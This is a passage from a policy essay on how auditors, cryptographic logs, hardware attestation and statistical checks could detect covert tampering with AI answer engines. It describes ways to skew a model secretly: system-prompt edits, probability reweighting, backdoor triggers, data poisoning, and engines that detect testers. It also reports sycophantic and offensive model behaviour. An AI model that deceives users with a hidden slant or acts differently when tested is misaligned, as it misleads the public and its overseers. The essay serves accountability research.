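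OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, and submit to independent audits. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also explains two rights researchers have under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by the authorities request internal data to study these risks. Article 40(12) lets a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, collect publicly accessible data from the service.

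The first right is much more useful for detecting tampering. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so little of what it shows users is public, but a vetted researcher might request data on how often it cited each newspaper in each country on every day of a campaign. In a close precedent, the research group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. The law treats harm to media pluralism as a risk in its own right, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources.

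The law's reach over the rest of the product is less clear. The designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT's search function, but many answers involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators decide otherwise, a slant in the model's weights might get scrutiny only when it affects answers based on a search. The audits check whether a company has met its duties under the act, and a company could have a thorough procedure for assessing election risks while its engine gives slanted answers about a particular vote.

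American companies have so far made promises but have not accepted duties of this kind. Anthropic says that it and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress give an evaluator legal authority to test AI used in government for hidden loyalties. The tests would cover the commercial models that most government offices use. The evaluator would report the results to Congress and publish them where possible. It could sit within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress and not to the president.

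It would be placed there because the bodies now able to test such models belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to find a loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to find one that favours the president. The executive also buys the companies' products and controls export licences for chips, so a company may shape its model to suit the government without being asked. The foundation argues that companies might welcome an independent evaluator, because they could then truthfully tell an official who wanted a secret bias that the evaluator would find it. That would be persuasive only if the evaluator could find the bias, and the AuditBench results suggest that it often could not.

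### When the owner chooses the auditor

An audit by invitation works best against an intruder or a rogue employee, whom the owner also wants to catch, and worst when the owner ordered the change. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about authority is strong, but it doesn't make METR's findings worthless, since an evaluator who is free to publish can still embarrass a company that shuts it out.

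Some terms of Transluce's audit at OpenAI would help against an owner who tampers. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on those findings if an executive had ordered skewed answers, but if the board were behind it, the findings would go to the people responsible.

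The rule on conversations with staff is a more serious obstacle, especially to proving intent. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager asked for a sentence against fluoride in the system prompt. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that it had asked for confirmation and not received it, unless it found the sentence independently.

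The other weakness is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model before release misses problems from earlier in development. For an answer engine, much of the danger comes after release, when somebody can change the system prompt in minutes. An auditor who inspects the live prompt and filters on 12 random days a year has only about a 15% chance of visiting during a skew that lasts the five days before a vote. The auditor also has to confirm that the version they are shown is the one users get.

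A complete history of changes is more useful to an auditor than repeated visits. The company keeps the history and could delete entries, but outsiders can check it against their own records of the engine's answers. For example, if a monitor records a sudden shift in answers about fluoride on a Tuesday, and the company's log shows no change to the prompt, filters, search rules or model that week, the auditor can ask the company about that day.

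## Proving which system is being served

An internal log of changes is better evidence if the provider can't secretly rewrite it. Even an accurate log doesn't prove which system is being served, because a provider can approve one system and serve another. Statistical identity tests may show that a model has changed, but not which model is now answering. A provider could supply stronger evidence by publishing the system's instructions, recording every version where outsiders can check the record, and using hardware or mathematics to prove which version produced an answer.

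### Published system prompts

After the "white genocide" replies of May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, as it had promised. The first ones were mostly technical instructions, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported no sign of political influence in them. xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had changed the prompt unnoticed, although it already had automatic mechanisms for detecting changes.

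Publishing Grok's system prompts let outsiders follow even small edits. In *15th July 2025*, Willison (2025) recorded an edit that xAI made after Grok's antisemitic replies that month. It told Grok not to search X or the web when users asked about its own identity or preferences, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the revised prompts also told Grok to always assume bias in the media and on X.

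The public version was incomplete, however. One of the instructions that xAI blamed for the July replies told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts published on GitHub. xAI called the instructions outdated, so it may have retired them before it began publishing in May. Staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went live.

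The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares nine AI companies and describes what each had published by 3 June 2026. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

| Company | System prompts published | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website and mobile apps, since August 2024, with a log of changes | Descriptions of the model's tools; the developer interface |
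| xAI | Grok on its website and on X, and text added to developers' requests | No update since December 2025 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None | Everything |

The institute's earlier *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) also found that six of those seven companies did not publish their system prompts. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not published theirs even though they have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks them to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

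An outsider can't tell whether xAI left its prompts unchanged for five months or stopped publishing the changes. Convovo's researchers found about 1,240 hidden tokens in each of their requests to Grok. With an up-to-date repository, they could have compared that number with the token count of the published text. If the text had been 300 tokens long, about 940 would have remained unexplained.

Publishing source code has a similar weakness. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a programming tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories to its developer's cloud storage. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, stopped the uploads with a setting on its own servers and then released the tool's 844,530 lines of code. The released code still contained the disabled upload feature, which the company could in theory reactivate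 from its servers without updating the program on users' computers.

### A log that outsiders can check

A provider that doesn't want to publish its prompts can publish fingerprints of them instead. A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, the short code described earlier. A tamper-evident log links these fingerprints so that nobody can remove one unnoticed:

1. Before each change goes live, the provider calculates the hash of every part of the system, including the system prompt, the weights, the output filters and the rules for choosing sources.
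2. It writes a log entry containing these hashes and the date.
3. It hashes the new entry together with the code from the previous one. If eₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function, the new code is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).
4. It signs the new code and publishes it with the entry. Newspapers, universities and rival companies save copies.
5. Anyone can recalculate the chain from the beginning and compare the last code with a saved copy.

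In a hypothetical example, a provider adds a sentence against fluoride to its system prompt a few days before a town votes on water fluoridation, and removes it afterwards.

| Date | Hash of the prompt | Code for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | a513 | 7c2e |
| 3 November | d80f | b91a |
| 9 November | a513 | 40df |

If the provider later deletes the middle entry, the last one follows 7c2e instead of b91a, and its code becomes, say, e6c8. A newspaper that saved 40df on 9 November can then prove that somebody rewrote the history. Real codes are usually 64 characters long, so the provider could not find a false history with the same final code by trial and error. Readers can also see that the provider used a different prompt for six days around the vote and then restored the old one. They can't see the temporary prompt's text, but an auditor can demand it and check it against d80f.

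Hashing doesn't always keep a short text secret, because someone who guesses the text can hash the guess and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it, and can then give the string to the auditor.

The log has two larger weaknesses. A provider could show different versions of it to different people, so those who save the codes have to compare them. The provider could also make a change and never log it, and the chain would not reveal the omission, although it does prove that nobody has removed an entry.

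*AEX* (2026) proposes applying signatures and chained hashes to individual answers. The engine's developer interface would return a signed receipt that ties a particular request to its reply. The receipt would not identify the model, but it would be much stronger evidence than a screenshot if a company deleted the reply or denied that its engine had written it, as long as the company could not disown the signature.

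### Attestation by secure hardware

To connect the log to the system that is actually answering, the provider can run the engine in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. The hardware can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the usual procedure, which would work as follows for an answer engine:

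1. The chip's maker ties a secret signing key to the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the server loads the engine's software, the chip calculates its hash, called a measurement.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement. The report can also carry an encryption key, so that only the measured software can read the user's question.
4. The user's device checks the signature against the maker's certificates, including a list of those the maker has withdrawn. It then compares the measurement with the expected value, which it could take from the public log.

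If either check fails, the device can refuse to send the question. A provider then couldn't hide a change by leaving it out of the log, because users' devices would reject the unlisted version.

Apple introduced a working system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple publishes measurements of its server software in a log, and its devices send requests only to servers running a listed version. Apple designed the system to protect privacy, and a server can still give slanted answers while keeping every question secret.

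The measurement has to cover everything that can alter an answer. A hash taken when the server starts would miss a system prompt that the software loads an hour later. Imamura describes an extension in which Linux hashes files as the server opens them and adds each hash to a register that allows additions but no deletions.

Even genuine weights and a genuine prompt are not enough, because software can adjust the model's probabilities just before it picks each word. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives the formula:

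P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ × s(w))

P(w) is the model's probability for word w, s(w) scores how much the tamperer wants that word, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model would describe fluoridation as "safe" 60% of the time and "disputed" 40%. If λ × s is 0.81 for "disputed" and zero for "safe", the percentages swap. Camargo proves that a rule of this type can reproduce any set of probabilities over words the original model could have chosen. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether the provider retrained the model or added such a rule. Attestation could settle the question, but only if the measurement includes the software that picks the words.

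Anyone can calculate the expected measurement of public software, but only the provider can do so for a proprietary engine with secret weights. A user of such an engine learns the hash of what is running but nothing about what it does. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble.

Imamura proposes running the audit inside secure hardware too. An auditing program, which anyone can inspect, examines the secret file and reports its findings together with the file's hash. The hardware signs the report, and users can check that the system serving them has the same hash. This design suits the case of a dishonest owner, because Imamura assumes that the developer may forge or swap certificates. His prototype ran a security scanner on Python code with Intel hardware. He notes that the file could also be a model's weights, so a similar program might put matched pairs of questions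 to a secret model and sign the scores. That would likely be harder than scanning a script, since the program would have to run the whole model.

The developer can also repeat the audit and disclose only the favorable results. If a slanted model has a 10% chance of passing each audit, a developer that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass. Imamura therefore recommends that the people relying on an audit decide in advance which tests they require. They could also require every attempt to go into the public log.

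*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that attestation lets users trust the developer less, but they still have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware and trust that the hardware can resist attack. Imamura's protocol doesn't protect against physical attacks, some of which are cheap. That matters more for an answer engine than for many other uses, because a provider that wants to tamper may have the servers in its own building. Hosting them with an independent company would reduce the risk.

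### Mathematical proofs of a model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains how this works for a language model. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment that fixes its weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the provider supplies a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that output from the given input.

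A proof of the model's computation could expose a hidden system prompt. If the proof lists only the user's question as input, but the system prompt also contained a sentence about fluoride, the provider has run a different computation from the one it must prove. The provider would have to disclose the system prompt or commit to it as well. Filters and search tools may still lie outside the proof.

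*Hollow-LLM Attack* describes a loophole in this scheme, in which a provider can commit to trivial weights that need hardly any real computation. The proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to, and those could equally belong to a model that somebody had trained to oppose fluoride.

Proving every answer takes a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes proving a random sample. The provider publishes a hash of its model and, while answering, records the scores behind each choice of token. If somebody requests an audit of an answer, the provider must prove that the recorded scores are consistent with the published model. For the largest open-source models, the records take about one kilobyte per token, or half a megabyte for a 500-token answer. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten answers of that length, the records would fill about six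 petabytes a week, though the provider could delete them once the deadline for requesting an audit passed.

Random audits are good at catching a provider that uses a cheaper model for many requests, but they often miss a narrow skew, because the 3/p rule given earlier applies to proofs as well as to questions. Audits that users request for their own answers would be more useful against a narrow skew, since the town's residents could ask for proof of which system produced their answers about fluoride.

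Researchers have also proposed ways to prove that a model came from a particular training process and dataset. *Can Open Be Too Open?* predicts that these methods will help once developers overcome the methods' technical limits, and adds that an outside party could vouch for the training instead. But proving that a developer used a certain dataset doesn't establish that the dataset was clean.

### Approval and data controls inside the company

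The public methods record what a provider released, whereas internal controls are meant to stop a bad version from being released. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each new model, and that someone independent confirm that the deployed version matches the approved one. The record should state who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it was supposed to behave. The company should regularly compare the hash of the weights in use with the approved hash. They also warn that checking the weights alone is not enough, because an intruder could replace the system prompt with one that contains the trigger for a backdoor.

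Checking is much harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving the full state of the model and its data at each step would probably require too much storage. Banerjee and Aarne think training runs that others can repeat exactly are a promising alternative, but one that needs more research.

For training data, they recommend:

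- storage that prevents anyone from altering a file after it is written, with regular checks of its hashes
- approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and a record of every filter applied to it
- the source and date of each web page, the name of the model that wrote any artificial data, and closer checks on data from outside suppliers
- separate teams for different filters, so that no insider knows how to evade them all
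- planted malicious samples, to test whether the filters still work.

These controls would make poisoning harder but would not rule it out. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier contained about 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would force an attacker to plant about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

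Some of the controls also have drawbacks. Separating the filter teams slows their work and concentrates knowledge of the whole process in a few people. *Secretly Loyal AIs* notes that most defences, such as secure logs and joint approval, already appear in the literature on AI security. Banerjee and Aarne consider the field seriously underdeveloped. Both can be right, since companies know how to require joint approval but not how to find carefully disguised poisoned data.

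Joint approval would probably have stopped the employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. It would be much less effective against a chief executive who can pressure both approvers. Giving one of the required approvals to someone outside the company would help, but it would slow releases.

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

1. Intelligence agencies and private security firms should attack AI companies' defences in planned exercises. These would begin with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for companies with large federal contracts.
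2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology should write voluntary security standards. They would cover attestation of both the model and its system prompt, at three levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop insiders and criminals with budgets of up to $1 million, and the highest to stop states that spend nearly $1 billion.
3. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where companies and security agencies share information about attacks, including poisoned data.
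4. Government research agencies should fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

The second recommendation is the most useful for the public, because attestation would let users check the system themselves. The exercises would help outsiders much less, since their results would be classified. They would also offer little protection if the government itself wanted the answers changed.

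### Search results, personal notes and frequent updates

A provider can record its rules for choosing sources, but it can't publish a fingerprint of future search results. If an outside search supplier stops including a newspaper, every fingerprint will still match. A signed list of the pages behind each answer would let users compare what the engine retrieved, but it wouldn't show them everything the engine passed over.

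Personal memory differs between users, so it has no common fingerprint either. Somebody could plant a note in the accounts of one town's residents without altering the prompt, the weights or the software. An app that displayed the full text sent to the model would let users look for notes they didn't recognise.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that an engine is fair. An engine that had been slanted against fluoride from its first day would pass every check. So would an engine that detected testers and gave them different answers. Volkswagen's emissions software behaved differently during tests, yet a check could have confirmed that customers' cars had the same program as the test cars. Attestation can, however, help users judge whether other evidence applies to them. If a university measures an engine's slant and records its fingerprint, a user whose device receives the same fingerprint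 has some reason to think the result still applies.

A review of an answer engine covers only the version reviewed, so each update needs a new review. The Future of Life Institute lists 25 updates to Anthropic's published prompts between August 2024 and June 2026, little more than one a month, and a volunteer could read them all. Filters and search rules may change far more often. If a provider made ten changes a day and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take five hours a day, and reviewers in a hurry might miss one added sentence. Some changes also can't wait, such as removing an instruction that makes an engine praise Hitler. A provider could let one person authorize emergency changes if it logged them immediately and had a second person review them within a day.

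## Telling tampering from updates, errors and outside influence

Suppose a monitor finds that, in the week before a town's vote, one engine's answers about fluoride moved 12 points against fluoride on a scale from −100 to +100. Rival engines' answers hardly changed, so the news is an unlikely cause. Somebody may have tampered with the engine, but a routine update, a technical fault, a side effect of training or planted web pages could produce the same shift. Each cause leaves different traces. Even after ruling out the alternatives to tampering, an investigator still needs evidence of intent.

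### Routine updates

Providers change their engines often and don't announce every change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its release, each combining many smaller adjustments.

An update to a model usually affects many subjects, so the investigator can compare the shift on fluoride with the shifts on 99 other topics over the same days. If a typical topic moved by 10 points, the update probably explains the 12-point shift on fluoride. If the others moved by two or three, the shift on fluoride needs a separate explanation. This works only if the investigator chose fluoride before looking at the shifts, because of the vote. Fluoride then has a one in 100 chance of having the largest shift by luck.

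Release notes help date a change, but the best check is to compare the old and new versions using the same search results. Outsiders can do this only while the provider still offers the old version, and usually only through the developer interface.

### Technical faults

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's explanation. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The third, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could make the system exclude the most likely next word.

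Some of the symptoms could have looked like targeting. Once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages tended to go there too, so one user could have repeated trouble while another had none. Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, recorded that many users accused Anthropic of making Claude worse to save money. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality on purpose and blamed the bugs alone. This is the company's own account, but the stray Thai characters support it, because producing them would not save money.

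A technical fault depends on how a request travels through the system, not on its political content. The investigator can therefore send questions about fluoride, arithmetic and cookery from the same accounts at the same times. If errors rise in all three subjects, a fault is the likely cause. If only the fluoride answers change, and they read as fluently as before, a fault is very unlikely. It is still possible, because a broken search index might lose a single newspaper and affect only the subjects that newspaper covers.

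Even the provider may need weeks to find the cause. The first bug appeared on 5 August, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), links to the full explanation on 17 September. Anthropic's tests had missed much of the problem, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. So a provider that says "we don't know yet" three days before a vote may be telling the truth.

A second episode, in 2026, was harder to classify as a fault or a decision. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes were responsible, each affecting a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. One reduced the model's reasoning effort. Staff had made these changes deliberately, though Anthropic denies that anyone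 meant to degrade the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the developer interface was unaffected, so someone who tested only that interface would have concluded that the complaints were unfounded.

### Side effects of training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people tend to rate agreement highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

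OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

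Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to favour anyone, but an outsider would have seen an unannounced change in the answers, followed within days by a second unannounced change that partly concealed the first. A leaked memo showing that managers had overruled their own testers would have looked damning.

Sycophancy pushes answers towards whatever each user already believes, while a tamperer normally wants everyone pushed the same way. To separate the two, the tester asks about fluoride from accounts that state different opinions. In this invented example, positive scores favour fluoride:

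| Opinion the user states | Before | After a sycophantic update | After tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports fluoride | +18 | +30 | +4 |
| None | +14 | +13 | −1 |
| Opposes fluoride | +8 | −5 | −6 |

The sycophantic update widens the gap between the answers given to supporters and opponents from 10 points to 35 and hardly changes the answers given to neutral users. The tampering shifts the answers to all three groups by about the same amount. In a town where most people already oppose fluoride, a sycophantic engine would also give more answers against it, so a tester who looked only at the average could mistake sycophancy for tampering.

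Other side effects do push answers in one direction. A model retrained to sound more cautious might dwell on the risks of everything, including fluoride. The investigator can test for this by asking about vaccines, mobile phone masts and food additives. But a patient owner could also choose a training method for its convenient side effects, and the investigator could never detect that from the answers alone.

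### Planted web pages

The best-known attempt to plant material for AI engines to find is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so the project suspected that they are meant for the programs that collect text for search engines and AI models.

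Researchers dispute how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's pages. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often to warn that the claim was disputed. They concluded that the references appeared mainly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about, and that there was little sign of successful manipulation.

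Part of the gap comes from the questions. NewsGuard used claims that it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts took the claim for granted or asked for an article supporting it. In an October 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, four chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, about a quarter of answers when the user wanted material for a pro-Russian argument, and 18% of answers overall. These studies support the view that planted pages can get into answers, especially on obscure subjects, but they don't establish that ordinary questions often bring up such pages or that the network has changed what the models have learned.

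If planted pages caused the shift on fluoride, the answers should cite those pages, and the shift should shrink when the tester turns web search off. If the pages went online in the same week as the shift, outsiders are the most likely cause. If they had been online since the summer and only one engine suddenly began to cite them, that engine's rules for choosing sources probably changed. The tester can also give an open-weight model the retrieved pages with and without the suspicious ones, to see how much of the 12-point shift those pages explain.

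Planted text is harder to trace once it has entered the training data, because the shift in answers persists when search is turned off. The shift should appear only with a new version of the model, and engines trained on the same parts of the web may share it.

### What a suspicious result is worth

Each of these checks can mislead. Suppose that one detected change in 200 is tampering. Nobody knows the true share, but it is likely to be small, given how often providers adjust their engines. Suppose too that a check flags 90% of the tampered cases and 5% of the others. Among 20,000 detected changes, the results would be:

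| Stage | Tampering | Other causes | Share that is tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detected changes | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Flagged by a second, fully independent check | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Flagged by a second check with the same weakness | 86 | 597 | 13% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds of tampering start at 1 to 199. A flag is 18 times as likely in a tampered case as in any other case (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 199, a probability of about 8%. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, giving 324 to 199, or about 62%. A third independent flag would raise the probability to about 97%.

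Real checks are seldom independent enough to justify the full multiplication. They often use the same answers, baseline and AI judge, so they tend to make the same errors. Longer replies, for instance, can trigger both an AI judge and a test that compares embeddings, which gives the investigator two flags from one cause. The last row of the table assumes that the second check flags 60% of the innocent changes that the first wrongly flagged, and 95% of the tampered ones that it correctly flagged. The second flag then raises the probability of tampering from 8% to only 13%.

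Checks are closer to independent when they can go wrong in different ways. A program that counts cited newspapers doesn't rely on an AI judge, and a second team with its own volunteers doesn't rely on the first team's accounts. Neither helps distinguish tampering from an innocent update that changed the answers, because both will correctly detect the change.

The share of changes assumed at the start to be tampering matters as much as the checks. For an unannounced change that affects one referendum in the final week before the vote, one in 20 might be fairer than one in 200, and a change with a single flag would then have about a 49% chance of being tampering. Investigators should set this share before they see which way the answers moved, or they will be tempted to choose a high one when they dislike the result.

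Documents can be stronger evidence than any number of statistical flags. Suppose investigators could find an authentic instruction to skew the answers in half of all tampered cases, and would wrongly believe they had found one in 1 of every 10,000 other cases. Such a discovery alone would raise the probability of tampering from 0.5% to 96%.

### Evidence of intent

The provider's change history is the place to start, because it can show who asked for a change and in what words. An instruction telling the model to stress doubts about fluoride is strong evidence that somebody wanted slanted answers. An instruction to be "more balanced" about fluoride is ambiguous, so investigators also need the messages around it. If the manager who requested it asked to see the effect on users in one town, it is hard to read the request as innocent. Investigators also need the complete history, since Naver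 won its case partly because the Korean regulator had picked five changes out of dozens.

Records disappear, particularly chat messages that are set to delete automatically. An investigator with solid evidence of a shift should ask the provider in writing to preserve its records, although a private request has no legal force.

Employees may know what the records leave out, but American law in 2026 protects them unevenly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A slanted answer about fluoride would not qualify. An older section of the state's labour code is more useful because it bars employers from punishing staff who tell a government agency about something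 they reasonably believe breaks a state or federal law. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so an engineer there could report a hidden slant as consumer deception. Federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

None of these laws reliably protects someone who goes to a newspaper first. The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law against deceptive business practices, has no whistleblower protection of its own. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any violation of federal law committed while developing or deploying AI.

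The EU's Whistleblower Directive goes further, protecting people who report breaches of EU consumer law. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The Directive also protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Skewed answers three days before a vote might count as an imminent danger, but a court would have to decide.

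A leaked prompt needs checking because anyone can write one. If the provider publishes fingerprints of its prompts, a journalist can hash the leaked text and look for a match, provided the leak includes any secret string the provider added before hashing. Without fingerprints, the journalist can put the leaked sentence into the developer interface and ask about fluoride again. If the answers move by about 12 points in the same direction as the original shift, the sentence could explain that shift. A forger could have run the same experiment first, so this result supports the leak but doesn't authenticate it.

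Regulators can compel companies to hand over information that outsiders can only request. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices, data handling and revenue (PPC Land, 2026). The inquiry concerned children's safety, but the FTC could use the same power to obtain the history of a system prompt. When it investigates a particular company, it can also issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, written answers and testimony. The European rules on access for auditors and researchers offer another way to get such information.

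### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat some covert tampering as consumer deception. The FTC (2026) reasons that companies advertise their systems as aiming for accurate answers and people rely on this, so a company that distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives may be breaking section 5 of the FTC Act. This reasoning is based on the test for deception that the agency has applied since 1984, under which a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's decisions.

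PPC Land explains that the statement excludes honest errors and lets companies pursue aims other than accuracy if they disclose them clearly. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. The statement doesn't define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is officially still a proposal and gives no effective date. Comments closed on 31 July. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would issue a final version. Even a final version would create no new legal duties. The law firm BCLP (2026) says policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an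 agency gives, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one.

Commenters on the FTC's proposed policy statement disagree more about who should judge accuracy than about secret deception. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue. TechFreedom (2026) accepts that AI products are not exempt from deception law. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the statement, but they also concede that the law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

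They object mainly that policing bias would let the government pressure companies over their answers. They argue that every language model reflects its developers' choices, so there is no unaltered version to measure a distortion against. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, and a vague standard encourages companies to give the answers officials prefer. The groups call this jawboning, which means improperly using official speech to compel private action. They point out that the statement's own examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices", come from one side of American politics, and that President Trump ordered the FTC to write the statement. The order was part of a campaign against state AI laws, and the statement singles out Colorado's.

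They also accuse the administration of applying its principles unequally. They know of no FTC investigation into the Grok incidents of 2025, and the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke company", lost its federal business when he ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Other disputes contributed to that order, so the two cases aren't fully comparable, but an AI company would still have reason to notice the difference in treatment.

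The objection is persuasive wherever the FTC would have to judge which answer is accurate. A government whose own chatbot at times refused to name the winner of the 2020 election is poorly placed to judge, and the next administration might favour different answers. It is much weaker where the agency only compares a company's promise with its instructions to the model. If a company promises even-handed answers about referendums but uses its system prompt to make the model stress doubts about fluoride, the FTC can show the contradiction without taking a position on fluoride. A company could avoid this by making no such promise, though it might lose customers.

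Accuracy is also the wrong standard for a slant that comes from selection. The three groups suggest requiring companies to disclose their system prompts instead. The text already exists, so publishing it doesn't force a company to take sides. They also cite a 2026 survey in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure. Disclosure would still not reveal any slant in the model's weights.

### False accusations and public reports

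Under the assumptions in the table, someone who published an accusation after every flag would be wrong about 11 times in 12. These false accusations would hurt both the company and its users. Warnings of bias make people discount an engine's answers, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with ChatGPT, so an unfounded warning makes them discount sound answers. A false claim that an engine is rigged could also move votes in the last days of an election campaign, and one side might invent the claim for that reason. Repeated false alarms also help real tamperers, because the public stops paying attention to accusations.

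Denials can also do harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's users felt "gaslit" in the weeks before Anthropic explained the problem. They were right that something had changed, even if those who suspected a motive were wrong. A careful report therefore separates four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the answers changed, that they moved towards one side, that a particular cause explains the change, and that somebody intended it.

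The report should give readers enough to repeat the work:

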